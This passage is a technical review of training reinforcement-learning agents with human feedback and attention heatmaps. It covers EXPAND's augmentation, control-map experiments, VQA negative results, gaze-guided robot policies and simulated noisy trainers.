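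Guan and colleagues say that the margin forces a bad action to end up at least 0.05 below the second-best one, but the formula they print doesn't do this. Once moving up has dropped to 0.499, the network no longer ranks it best and the loss is zero, although the gap is only 0.001. Before that point, the margin adds a constant 0.05 to the loss, and a constant has no effect on the direction or size of the training step. Anyone who reimplements the method should probably use

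max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) + m)

for bad actions, where b is the best of the other actions. This version keeps pushing until the gap reaches 0.05.

Unlike TAMER, EXPAND needs no separate function to predict the trainer's feedback, because the verdicts directly adjust the values the agent uses to choose actions. But it assumes that a verdict compares the action with the best one available. COACH, another method for learning from a trainer, assumes that people judge an action against how the agent currently plays. If a trainer praises a weak agent for a mediocre move because it was better than the previous ten, EXPAND will learn that the move is as good as any. An oracle made from an expert agent doesn't judge a beginner more leniently, so the oracle experiments can't show how much such praise would hurt learning.

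### Blurring everything outside the boxes

For every frame that the trainer has judged, the program makes additional training images in which the boxed objects stay sharp and everything else is blurred. Guan and colleagues call this context-aware data augmentation. Ordinary augmentation, such as shifting or cropping the picture, has to be limited to small changes because there are no boxes to show which parts can be safely altered.

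Let M be a mask that is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside them, x the original image and G(x) a blurred version of the whole image. The copy is then

f(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · G(x).

The published paper prints the reverse. Its equation 6, x · (1 − M) + G(x) · M, blurs the pixels where the mask is 1, so it would smear the ball and the paddles and leave the background sharp. The surrounding prose and the example images make it clear that the blur belongs outside the boxes. The slip probably arose when the formula was carried over from the 2020 version. There, Guan and colleagues add that the formula gives blurred relevant regions with the mask M and blurred irrelevant regions with the inverted mask, ¬M. The later paper omits that remark.

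Coding the equation as printed would train the agent to act the same whether or not it can see the ball clearly. If a pixel of the ball has a brightness of 0.9 and a blurred value of 0.2, the correct formula leaves it at 0.9, while the printed one lowers it to 0.2. The agent would perform worse than expected, but no error message would appear, so it's worth checking a few of the blurred copies before training starts.

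The method makes five blurred copies of each judged frame, using filters 5 or 11 pixels wide and different blur strengths. Using 12 copies instead of 5 improved results only slightly in Pixel-Taxi and Pong. The method blurs regions instead of blacking them out because a black patch can mean something in a game, like the black square that marks the destination in Pixel-Taxi.

### Two ways to use the blurred copies

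First, the program applies the advantage loss to the copies too, with the same verdict. If moving up was good in the original frame, it should still be good when the background is blurred.

Second, an invariance loss penalises any change in the action values between the original and the copies:

L_I = average over copies and actions of |Q(s, a) − Q(f(s), a)|.

In the earlier Pong frame, the values for up, stay and down were 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. If the network gives 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 for one of the blurred copies, the differences are 0.15, 0 and 0.15, so the invariance loss for this copy is their average, 0.10. The network was evidently using something in the background. If the trainer called moving up good, the advantage loss is zero on the original frame, where up has the highest value, and 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on the copy, where down has the highest value. The advantage loss depends only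 on how the judged action compares with the best one, whereas the invariance loss penalises a change in any action's value, including actions that the trainer never saw.

The complete feedback loss is

L_F = 1.0 × L_A + 0.1 × L_I,

where L_A is the advantage loss on the original frames and their copies, and the network also trains on the usual DQN loss from the game's reward. The invariance loss gets a small weight for a good reason. As Guan and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper, a network can bring it down to zero by giving every action the same value in every situation, and such a network is useless for choosing.

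After training, the agent plays from ordinary images without boxes, as it does with the KL attention loss. But during training, EXPAND relies heavily on the assumption that whatever lies outside the boxes doesn't matter. If the rules for Asterix miss an enemy, the invariance loss penalises the network when its output changes because that enemy is blurred.

The blur limits the damage because a blurred enemy is still visible. An evenly coloured object 8 pixels wide keeps its inner 4 × 4 pixels unchanged under a 5-pixel filter, and even the wider filter leaves a smudge in the right place. A network that reacts the same way to the enemy and its smudge satisfies the invariance loss and can still dodge. For the same reason, blurring is a fairly weak way to teach an agent that an object is irrelevant. According to the 2020 paper, the ideal would be to change the objects themselves, for example by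 moving the other passengers in Pixel-Taxi, but this is very difficult even in simulation.

### Results with the oracle

Guan and colleagues compared EXPAND with DQN-Feedback, the same agent trained with verdicts but no boxes, and with DQN-TAMER, which combines TAMER with a deep Q-network. They ran each method five times per game with different random seeds.

In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND reached near-optimal play with about 35% fewer samples. In Enduro-1000, it scored consistently above 60 after 80,000 samples, while DQN-TAMER needed 120,000. It also scored considerably higher than DQN-TAMER in Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge. Only the comparison with DQN-Feedback isolates the effect of the boxes. EXPAND clearly beat DQN-Feedback in four games and tied with it in Montezuma's Revenge, although the caption to the learning curves claims a win in all five. The tie may be because the first room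 always has the same layout, so an agent can learn the route from an expert's verdicts alone, without learning which objects matter.

The designers' conference slides report the 35% as a reduction in both game samples and feedback. This counts the same saving twice, because the program asks for feedback at fixed intervals, so an agent that needs fewer episodes also needs less feedback. In the taxi game, Guan and colleagues reported in 2020 that EXPAND used about 130,000 samples and about 30,000 pieces of feedback, while verdicts alone used about 170,000 samples and over 40,000 pieces of feedback. In both cases the feedback is roughly a quarter of the samples, as one would expect if the oracle judged every frame of every fourth episode.

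EXPAND trains on five extra copies of each judged frame, so Guan and colleagues tested whether extra copies would help even if they ignored the boxes. They replaced EXPAND's copies with ones that were either blurred all over or randomly cropped. Neither kind helped, and in some games they made the agent worse, so the extra copies alone can't explain the gain. But blurring the whole image also blurs the ball, so this comparison doesn't show how precise the boxes have to be. None of the comparisons used boxes in the wrong places.

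Using the blurred copies for both losses worked best, but using them for only one still beat DQN-Feedback by a wide margin. In the 2020 paper, the designers also measured how strongly the highlighted objects influenced the agent's choices, and found that EXPAND agents came to rely on them earlier in training. They caution that this score is not necessarily strongly linked to better play.

### Two rival methods that failed

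Guan and colleagues also tried two other ways of using the boxes in training, both adapted from supervised learning. Both did badly. A builder can learn something about the methods from these results, but less than it first appears.

Attention-Align uses an attention loss. An added network module produces the agent's own attention map, and the loss penalises the squared difference between that map and the trainer's boxes. Attention-Align failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. Guan and colleagues suggest that the goals of matching the boxes and collecting reward conflict, and that reinforcement learning may be too unstable for this kind of loss.

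That may be right, but other explanations are at least as plausible. The loss weight of 0.1 came from earlier work on supervised learning and may be too high for this agent, just as λ = 10 was for Pani and Yang's robots. The method fails even in games where the agent learns well from verdicts alone, which suggests that the extra loss is overwhelming the rest of the training signal. The added module could also be at fault. Training the same network with the attention weight at zero, and then at several small values, would separate these explanations. Until someone does that, the result is evidence against this implementation, not against attention losses in reinforcement learning generally. The later game-playing agents in *Learning to Explain*, for example, learned well with penalties for departing from a guide's mask.

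Ex-AGIL is a masking method. It trains a network to predict the trainer's boxes for frames the trainer hasn't seen, then uses the predictions to filter the image before the policy receives it. It improved on DQN-Feedback only in Pong and hurt performance in the more visually complex games. Guan and colleagues say this is because the predicted boxes may be wrong in new situations and because the boxes never act directly on the policy network.

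The order of training may have made things worse. AGIL, the method that Ex-AGIL adapts, first trains its attention network on recorded human gaze and only then trains the policy. Ex-AGIL trains both at once, so early on the policy's input passes through a filter that is mostly guesswork and keeps changing. Pong has three relevant objects on a plain background, so its filter is probably easy to learn. EXPAND avoids the problem because it uses boxes only for frames that the trainer has judged and never hides anything in the original image.

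### The human trial

All of these comparisons used the oracle. To test whether people could replace it, Guan and colleagues had three graduate students train agents on Enduro-1000. Each method had three runs. The students gave feedback every ten episodes instead of every four, with about five minutes per request and at most 30 minutes in total.

The students watched the recording in a video player and could pause it or change its speed. They pressed one key for a good action, another for a bad one and a third to give no verdict. They could draw boxes with the mouse, but usually they only had to deselect irrelevant ones, because an object detector and tracker had already outlined the lanes and cars. The program applied each response to all the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier, on the assumption that the same objects mattered throughout that stretch.

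In the time available, the students gave an average of 2,026 verdicts with boxes for EXPAND and 2,405 plain verdicts for DQN-Feedback. EXPAND did significantly better even though it received about 16% fewer verdicts.

This comparison is fair in an important way because it gives both methods the same amount of human time. EXPAND had to make up for the time the boxes took, and it did, which supports the claim that boxes can be worth a trainer's time in this game. The result also shows that EXPAND can work with feedback that is sparser than an oracle's and probably less consistent. If the oracle judged every frame of every fourth episode in Enduro too, it would have given about 20,000 pieces of feedback by the time EXPAND had used 80,000 samples, roughly ten times as many as the students gave.

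A student who gave 2,026 verdicts with boxes in 30 minutes would have given more than one every second, which is faster than anyone can draw boxes. The tracker must have carried the boxes from frame to frame, and the totals may well include every frame to which the program applied a single key press. If so, the small gap between 2,026 and 2,405 is weak evidence of how many separate decisions the students made, and it can't show that boxes take little effort to provide in a game without a good detector.

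With only three runs per method, one unusually attentive student could have shifted the average. The trial also left out Attention-Align, Ex-AGIL and the copies that ignore the boxes, so it is still unknown whether the oracle ranked those methods as people would. The trial cannot show how accurately the oracle predicted the results with people, because the amount of feedback and the interval between requests changed along with the trainer.

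Enduro was also a convenient choice because the relevant objects are nearly always the road, the player's car and the cars ahead, which a detector can find easily. In Montezuma's Revenge, relevance changes as the player moves, so a trainer would have to keep revising the boxes, and a response that covers 1.8 seconds of play could easily mark the wrong object. That is also the game in which perfect boxes from the oracle brought no improvement over verdicts alone.

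The largest doubt about the human trial comes from the detector that suggested boxes to the students. A student who left the boxes unchanged would have submitted all the lanes and cars, which is almost exactly what the oracle's rule for Enduro highlights. The trial may therefore have combined real human verdicts with regions that mostly came from a program. Counting how often the students changed the boxes would help show whether it did. A third group of runs, using human verdicts and the detector's unedited boxes, would be a better test. If those agents did as well as EXPAND, the students' choice of regions would have contributed nothing measurable.

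## Testing whether the content of the heatmap matters

An extra loss can help a policy regardless of where it directs the policy's attention, so an improvement over training without heatmaps doesn't show that the heatmaps helped by marking the right places. The loss may act as regularization, limiting how closely the policy fits its training data so that it does better on new data. A policy that has memorised the background of its demonstrations might improve with any penalty that makes memorising harder, even one that directs its attention to a blank wall.

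To test whether the heatmap's content matters, the builder has to change only the map and keep the same loss and network. Guan and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested EXPAND against ordinary augmentation that ignored the boxes.

### What each control map rules out

| Control | How to make it | What it means if the control does as well as the correct map |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform map | Give every patch the same weight | The extra loss, or more even attention, explains the gain |
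| Central map | Put a blob in the middle of every image | Concentrating attention, or a habit of looking at the middle, explains the gain |
| Random map | Draw a random weight for each region | Almost any target would do |
| Shuffled map | Use the correct map of a different image | The general style of the maps explains the gain |
| Inverted map | Give the most weight to the regions that had the least | Even a wrong target would do |
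| Object map | Mark the task objects from simulator state or a detector | Marking objects explains the gain, and human attention adds nothing |
| Learned attention | Let the policy find useful regions from its own rewards or errors | Human data is unnecessary |

With the KL attention loss, an inverted heatmap can be nearly the same control as a uniform one when the image has many patches. For the four-patch target (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), subtracting each weight from 1 and normalizing gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which clearly steers attention away from the first patch. If the image has 256 patches and one of them holds 0.7 of the weight, the inverted map gives that patch about 0.001 and every other patch about 0.004. A uniform map also gives each patch about 0.004.

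Shuffled maps are a stricter test. The slope of the loss for each patch is λ(S − G), so when the maps are unrelated to the images, the slope averages over many frames to λ(S − Ḡ), where Ḡ is the average map of the whole dataset. Suppose the correct maps put 0.7 on the left patch in half the frames and 0.7 on the right patch in the other half, with 0.1 on each remaining patch. A policy trained with the correct maps can learn which side to attend to in each frame, while one trained with shuffled maps can only learn to put 0.4 on both the left and right patches in every frame.

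That average can still be useful. In a dataset of robot demonstrations, the policy might learn from it to attend to the table and ignore the ceiling. If the correct maps produce better results than the shuffled ones, they must contain information specific to each image. Shuffling within a single task is a stricter test, because the average map for one task already shows roughly where its objects tend to be. The builder should also reshuffle on every pass through the data, since a large network might otherwise memorise the wrong pairings.

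### When wrong maps worked as well as correct ones

The clearest warning comes from visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers written questions about images. These models often guess from the question alone. For example, if most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" without using the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this guessing because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets.

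HINT and SCR are two methods meant to correct the habit by making models rely on the regions that people considered important. HINT ranks the regions by how strongly each affects the model's answer and penalises differences from the human ranking. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, and when the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more. Both methods improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 percentage points, and the gains seemed to come from the human guidance.

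Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by replacing the human importance scores with wrong ones. They subtracted each score from 1, which reverses the ranking, so the models learned to rely on the regions people had considered least important. They also tried random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

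| Importance scores | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% |

With inverted scores, both methods came within 0.3 percentage points of their results with the correct ones. HINT gained 8.1 points with the human scores and 7.9 with the inverted ones, so the correct content accounts for at most 0.2 points of its gain. The result with redrawn random scores is even more striking, because those scores changed too often for the model to learn anything from them about where to look.

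The versions with correct, inverted and random scores did not differ from one another by a statistically significant amount, but all of them differed significantly from the original model. HINT with human scores agreed with its inverted and random versions on 90% to 92% of questions, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. The inverted and random versions agreed with one another slightly more often, on 94% to 97%. So the human scores probably did change some answers, but about as many for the worse as for the better.

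Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as regularization. The original model got 84.0% of the training questions right, while HINT and SCR with human scores got 73.9% and 75.9%. Fitting the training data less well made the models rely less on the common answers, which raises accuracy on VQA-CPv2. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, both methods reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

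To test the explanation, they replaced the importance scores with a crude penalty that pushes the model's score for every answer towards zero, including the correct one. Applying it to just 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%, about as much as the human guidance had. This shows that an improvement of this size on VQA-CPv2 is no evidence that a model has learned where to look, though it doesn't prove that all these methods work the same way.

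Another possibility is that the content could have helped but the methods failed to convey it. Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the region with the most influence on each correct answer was among the three most relevant. Even with the human scores, it was not among them for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. Both figures were higher with the wrong scores, so the human scores did make the models rely more on relevant regions, but not enough to make them more accurate.

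Later work supports this second reading to some extent. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) trains a model to match the human importance scores and also uses them in three other ways. The model has to answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain when it has only the unimportant ones, and give little weight to unimportant regions in the full image. This improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points on questions with changed answer patterns, and the improvement disappeared with random scores. The choice of loss can therefore determine whether this kind of human data is useful.

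Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found a more basic problem with the earlier tests. VQA models often receive a list of objects from a detector instead of the raw image, and the detector makes mistakes. Only 30% of the training questions in their main dataset came with all the information needed to answer them. If a question is about a cow that the detector has mislabelled, a heatmap can direct the model to the right place, but the input there still won't identify a cow.

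Researchers corrected the missing and mislabelled objects in the training data, then tested on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. AttAlign, a simple attention loss with a reputation for being ineffective, raised accuracy on questions with changed answer patterns from 62.5% to 66.2%. In the usual test, without these corrections, it lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 42.3%.

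Part of this improvement came from better maps. The usual method marks any detected object that overlaps the right location, even if it is the wrong object. Trained on the same corrected data, AttAlign scored 64.0% with these looser maps, 2.2 points less than with maps that also checked each object's identity. This suggests that the content of the maps matters, although the stricter maps also used all-or-nothing scores instead of graded ones, which may have contributed to the difference.

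### Control maps on a real robot

*GazeAct* offers the most direct test of control maps with a robot. For the paper's main result, Pani and colleagues trained policies for 18 real-world tasks with and without recorded human gaze, using the same demonstrations and number of training steps. They ran each policy 100 times per task. Half the runs used the familiar set-up and half changed it, for example by moving a cup or adding unfamiliar objects.

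Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. The gain was 11.0 percentage points in the familiar set-up and 10.0 in the changed one. By task, it ranged from 3 points for hammering a nail to 25 for placing a cup on a plate. With 1,800 attempts per method, random variation between attempts is very unlikely to explain the gain. But regularization could also have produced this pattern, including the improvement on all 18 tasks.

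The evidence about content comes from six of the tasks, on which Pani and colleagues also trained policies with uniform, central and synthetic maps. The synthetic maps came from GLC, the gaze predictor Pani and Yang had used. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | No map | Uniform | Central | Synthetic | Recorded gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup onto plate | 39 | 36 | 43 | 58 | 64 |
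| Cup into container | 66 | 57 | 59 | 69 | 73 |
| Towel into basket | 78 | 62 | 73 | 80 | 90 |
| Cube onto plate | 73 | 57 | 63 | 77 | 82 |
| Syringe onto tray | 46 | 38 | 44 | 56 | 61 |
| Open rice cooker | 55 | 47 | 51 | 63 | 71 |
| Average | 59.5 | 49.5 | 55.5 | 67.2 | 73.5 |

The VQA result did not recur here. Only the maps that depended on the scene improved on using no map. Uniform maps lowered the robot's score by 10 points, so adding just any extra loss was not enough to help. Central maps lowered it by 4, so a concentrated target was not enough either.

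These controls don't rule out some other explanations. The uniform maps push the policy to spread its attention, which may harm a robot that has to grasp a small object, so they are fairly easy to beat. The central maps are sharper but ignore the scene. Pani and colleagues didn't test shuffled gaze, which would have had the same sharpness and typical layout as the correct maps. They also didn't test a map that marks only the cup and the plate. So the experiment shows that the location of the weight matters, but not that people choose locations better than an object detector would.

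The synthetic maps recovered about 55% of the gain from recorded gaze:

(67.2 − 59.5) / (73.5 − 59.5) = 7.7 / 14.0 ≈ 0.55.

How far to trust this depends on the number of attempts. The figures for no map and for recorded gaze come from the main experiment, with 100 attempts per task. Pani and colleagues don't state the number for the other maps, but it was probably also 100, since 50 attempts could not produce odd percentages such as 69 and 77. That would make 600 attempts per map. The standard error of the difference between recorded and synthetic gaze is then

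√(0.735 × 0.265 / 600 + 0.672 × 0.328 / 600) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points. The gap of 6.3 points therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 12 points. If the full gain from recorded gaze really is 14 points, the synthetic maps could have recovered anything from about a fifth of it to nine-tenths.

Recorded gaze did better on all six tasks, which makes a real advantage more likely. However, the interval accounts only for random variation between attempts. Training the same policy again from a different random start could also change its success rate, and one comparison per task isn't enough to measure that effect.

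GLC was also the only synthetic source. When Pani and Yang replaced it with a different predictor in their simulated experiments, almost all the benefit disappeared, so the 55% may not be typical of synthetic maps. A predictor that also receives the written instruction might recover more of the benefit.

Errors in the recorded maps may have weakened their result. Gaze points transferred to the other camera views landed an average of 1.36 patches from where a human annotator placed them, and failed transfers were replaced with the same kind of central blob used in the central control.

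A poorly chosen guidance weight, λ, can also hide the value of good heatmap content. With recorded gaze, average success was 73.5% at λ = 0.001, 58.0% at λ = 0.01 and 38.0% at λ = 10. Someone who tested only λ = 0.01 would have found recorded gaze slightly worse than no map and might have concluded that gaze was useless. Researchers should therefore tune λ separately for each map they compare.

### Attention learned without human data

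Even if maps that mark the right places beat every uninformative control, an agent might have found those places by itself. Zhu and colleagues' policies, for instance, improved with maps of the regions that affected the policies' own predictions. *Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparable baseline for reinforcement learning, using differences in reward to teach an agent where to look.

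Lee and colleagues' method adds a small module that places one soft oval over the image features. Five numbers set the oval's position, size and tilt. The module weakens features outside the oval but not those inside it. Because it changes the features, it stays in the policy after training. The module can learn from the ordinary reward alone, but Lee and colleagues also give it a second training signal.

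That signal comes from comparing similar images with different outcomes. The program takes one stored image (the anchor) and searches for images that the network represents in a similar way. From these it picks one that led to a higher total reward than the anchor and one that led to a lower total reward. If a robot pushed a block successfully in one case and missed it in another, whatever differs between the two images probably matters, such as the gap between the gripper and the block. The loss is

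max(0, D(anchor, better) − D(anchor, worse) + α),

where D is the distance between two images after the oval has weighted their features, and α is a margin. Suppose α is 0.2 and the oval is over the background, where all three images look alike. The distances might be 0.30 to the better image and 0.35 to the worse one, which gives a loss of 0.15. If moving the oval to the gripper changes the distances to 0.15 and 0.55, the loss drops to zero. No person has to say that the gripper matters.

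Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. A network with only the oval, trained only through the ordinary reward, reached 50% success in fewer steps than a standard network on five of the six tasks. Some of the benefit in a heatmap test can therefore come from having the network focus on one place, even if no one tells it which place.

The comparison loss added little on easy tasks but a lot on some hard ones. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the standard network needed 1.17 times as many steps as the oval alone and 1.87 times as many as the full method. The largest improvement in any task was by a factor of 2.52. When the pushing task included irrelevant objects, the oval alone did worse than the standard network, and finding the right place required the comparison loss.

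The extra computation slowed training by about a third per step, but on the pushing task the full method still reached 50% success in 20% less time. A human heatmap should do at least as well as this baseline to be worth collecting. However, the baseline needs rewards that vary from one attempt to another, so it is a poor fit for tasks in which almost every early attempt earns nothing, and a person's knowledge of what matters could be most valuable in those tasks. Its single oval also can't cover two objects that are far apart, such as a cup and a plate.

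A simpler baseline rewards the agent for concentrating its attention, regardless of where. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, tried this with text classifiers, which attend to words. Their penalty is the entropy of the attention weights, scaled so that even attention scores 1. With four words, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score about 0.68 in any order, so the penalty contains no information about which word matters.

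The penalty still made the classifiers' attention look somewhat more like human annotation on all three datasets. An agent's attention can therefore become more human-like without any human data, so a closer resemblance to people isn't evidence that the agent learned anything from human maps. The penalty was also easy to set too high. In a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, a weight of 0.06 reduced the F-score from 0.815 to about 0.793, and in one example the attention was concentrated on the word "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other.

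### When gaze changes where a model looks but not how well it does

Training a model on human gaze can clearly change its attention while barely affecting its performance. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained an image classifier's attention to match maps of where people had looked in photographs, and trained a second copy with shuffled maps. On all five measures, the correct maps brought the classifier's attention closer to human gaze, and closer than the shuffled maps did, but the classifier's accuracy at recognising objects stayed the same.

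The shuffled maps also made the classifier slightly more human-like, as expected if they teach the average map. The classifier's preference for people and animals over other objects rose from 0.021 to 0.025 with shuffled maps and to 0.029 with the correct ones, so the shuffled maps produced about half of the increase. Without the shuffled control, the whole increase would have looked like the effect of human gaze on each particular image.

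*CAMAL* (2026) supports the same conclusion, using maps made from object outlines. The maps consistently improved the model's attention, but the gains in task performance were smaller and depended on the setting.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* tests a different use of gaze, without heatmaps, on questions that require looking closely, such as reading charts, counting objects and finding details in large pictures. The researchers tracked 58 people's eyes over 7,109 trials and gave the fixations to a large vision-language model, which wrote out a solution to each question with image coordinates for the evidence at each step. A smaller model then learned from these solutions and answered new questions without gaze data.

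In different versions of the test, the researchers required the large model to write a step for every fixation, use only a selection of them, or treat them as hints and add other places if necessary. As controls, they shuffled the fixations between questions or left them out. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks. Gaze alignment measures how well the model's coordinates predict human fixations, and zero means no better than a uniform map.

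| Fixations given to the large model | Accuracy | Gaze alignment (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| All, each with its own step | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| All, shuffled between questions | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| A selection | 62.8% | 0.82 |
| Hints that it could ignore or add to | 65.3% | 0.84 |
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 |

In the top two rows, shuffling destroyed the resemblance to human gaze and left accuracy unchanged. That alone would suggest that the content of gaze doesn't matter for accuracy, as in the VQA case. But both versions scored about 8 points lower than using no fixations, and the small model had already scored 55.5% before any of this training. Forcing the large model to explain every fixation seems to have produced such poor solutions that correct fixations couldn't help. The researchers found that models trained this way kept returning to the same places and their reasoning became confused.

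A second shuffled control supports this explanation. When the large model could treat the fixations as hints, shuffling them reduced accuracy from 65.3% to 63.4%, so their content added about 2 points when the method used it sensibly. Alignment fell only from 0.84 to 0.68, probably because the large model had instructions to trust the image over the fixations whenever the two conflicted.

The hints added only 1.1 points compared with no fixations, and that advantage disappeared with more training. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the models on over 100,000 questions without gaze. The model that had learned from hints and the one that had learned without gaze both reached the same 68.8% accuracy. The gaze-trained model still gave more reliable evidence, with 84.1% of its coordinates on or near the right object, compared with 79.8% for the other. That difference might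 matter to someone who wants to check a model's reasoning.

### Why the studies disagree

Models score higher on VQA-CPv2 when they rely less on common answers, so almost any disruption to training helps. Disruption does not help a robot in this way, and a robot may miss the cup if its attention is in the wrong place. This is probably why uniform maps hurt the robot while inverted ones helped the VQA models. Recognising the main object in a photograph rarely depends on precise attention, so better-placed attention could do little to improve the classifier that Knights trained.

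The studies also differ in how much the model could learn from its other training. The reasoning models had over 100,000 further questions with known answers, enough to catch up without gaze. *GazeAct* has 300 demonstrations of each task, and a policy that must learn what matters in the scene from so few examples has more to gain from a map. An easy test of this explanation would be to train with 50, 100 and 300 demonstrations and check whether the benefit of gaze shrinks as the number grows.

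If agents trained with correct and wrong maps perform equally well, the content may be worthless, but it's also possible that the loss fails to convey the content, the relevant objects are missing from the input or λ is too high. Before giving up on the maps, a builder should check whether the correct ones at least moved the agent's attention to the right regions. If they didn't, the experiment hasn't yet tested whether the content matters.

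Reliably detecting a gap of 3 percentage points at success rates around 70% also takes about 3,700 attempts per map, several times as many as in the six-task comparison. On a real robot, at 30 seconds per attempt, that is about 31 hours per map, not counting the time to reset the scene. It makes sense to run most of the controls in simulation and use the robot only for the two that *GazeAct* lacks, shuffled gaze and a plain object map.

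## Comparing the stand-in with real people

Control maps can show that a policy learns from what its heatmaps highlight, but not whether it would learn as well from a person, who gives far less feedback than a program and makes different mistakes. To test that, researchers either deliberately add errors to the oracle's feedback or, much less often, replace the oracle with people.

### Making an oracle err

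The simplest change is to have the oracle give feedback less often or less accurately. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) control this with two settings in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. The likelihood L is the probability that the oracle gives feedback at a given step, and the consistency C is the probability that the feedback is correct. With L = 0.1 and C = 0.8, an agent that takes 1,000 steps gets about 100 pieces of feedback, and about 20 of them are wrong.

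Karalus and Lindner's oracle sometimes answers at random, which does less damage than answering wrongly. When there are only two possible answers, a random one is right half the time, so an oracle that answers at random 20% of the time is wrong only 10% of the time.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a more varied set of simulated teachers. Each teacher compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. The program knows the true reward in each clip, R, and a perfect oracle always picks the clip with more of it. A less reliable teacher picks A with probability

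1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B))),

where β sets how rational the teacher is. At β = 1, a teacher picks A 95% of the time if it is 3 points better than B, but only 52% of the time if it is 0.1 points better. These errors fall mostly on close calls, as many human errors probably do.

Each of the other teachers differs from the perfect oracle in one way. The benchmark does not cover heatmaps, so the last column of the table gives the closest heatmap equivalent.

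| Teacher | Departure from the perfect oracle | Closest heatmap error |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Errs mostly when the clips are nearly equal | Confuses objects of similar relevance |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time | Puts weight on the wrong object |
| Skip | Gives no answer when neither clip contains much reward | Provides no map for the frame |
| Equal | Calls two clips with similar rewards equal | Gives several objects the same weight |
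| Myopic | Counts a reward 10 steps before the end of the clip at 35% of its value | Marks what mattered at a different moment |

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect oracle and with Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stochastic. On the hard task of walking on four legs, they did better with Skip and Equal than with the perfect oracle. Wrong answers therefore harmed these agents more than missing ones, which is a reason to let a human trainer leave a frame unmarked.

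An unmarked frame should then add nothing to the attention loss. Giving it a uniform map would push the policy to spread its attention evenly, which the trainer never asked for.

### From wrong verdicts to wrong heatmaps

A verdict can only be right, wrong or missing, but a heatmap can go wrong in more ways. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a plate, and the correct map gives each object half the weight. A builder can add four kinds of error to the oracle's maps:

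- A missed object: the program deletes the plate, and normalizing the map raises the cup's weight to 1.
- A false highlight: the program adds a bottle, and each of the three objects gets a third of the weight.
- Displacement: the program moves the blob away from the cup.
- Delay: the program pairs each image with an earlier map. At 30 frames a second, a delay of half a second is 15 frames.

The oracle's errors do much less damage when they vary randomly across similar frames, because the KL attention loss pulls the policy towards the average of those frames' maps. If the oracle omits the plate in a random 20% of frames and gives it half the weight in the rest, the average map still gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the weight, and the policy learns to attend to it. But if the oracle omits the plate whenever the plate is white, the average map for scenes with white plates gives the plate no weight.

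Averaging also removes most of the error from random displacement, but not the error from a constant shift. If a blob has a width of 10 pixels and the program shifts it by a fresh random amount each time, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels in each direction, the average is a blob in the right place with a width of √(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2 pixels, which is hardly worse than the original. But a badly calibrated eye tracker shifts every point in the same direction, so if a thousand maps are all 20 pixels too far left, their average will be too.

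### Why independent errors are the easy case

Suppose five people each mark the most important object in a scene, and each is right with probability 0.8. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

Taking the majority answer has cut the error rate from 20% to 6%. Now suppose that everyone misjudges the same 20% of scenes. Each person is still right 80% of the time, but so is the majority, and asking a hundred more people wouldn't help.

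Real errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If 10% of scenes fool everyone and each person independently errs on one in nine of the remaining scenes, individual accuracy is again 80%. A majority vote of five people is then right about 89% of the time, and adding more people cannot raise that above 90%.

Results from Yu and colleagues show that feedback barely better than chance can help an agent learn if the errors are independent. In Cart-Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. When the oracle gave feedback at every step with a consistency of 0.5, its answers were coin flips, and all four methods of learning from them did badly. At a consistency of 0.51, one method did slightly better than learning without feedback. A likely reason is the amount of feedback. With 10,000 independent answers to the same question, each right 51% of the time, the majority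 is right about 98% of the time.

No person answers the same question 10,000 times, and people often make the same errors, so averaging across people would not remove those errors. Atari players, for example, rarely look at the oxygen bar in Seaquest. A simulated trainer that omits each object from a random fifth of frames would look less reliable than these players. But an agent could learn about the oxygen bar from the simulated trainer, which still marks it in most frames, and not from the players. A test with random errors can therefore show that a method tolerates noise, but it gives little evidence about whether the method tolerates the errors people make.

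### What happens when the model of the person is slightly wrong

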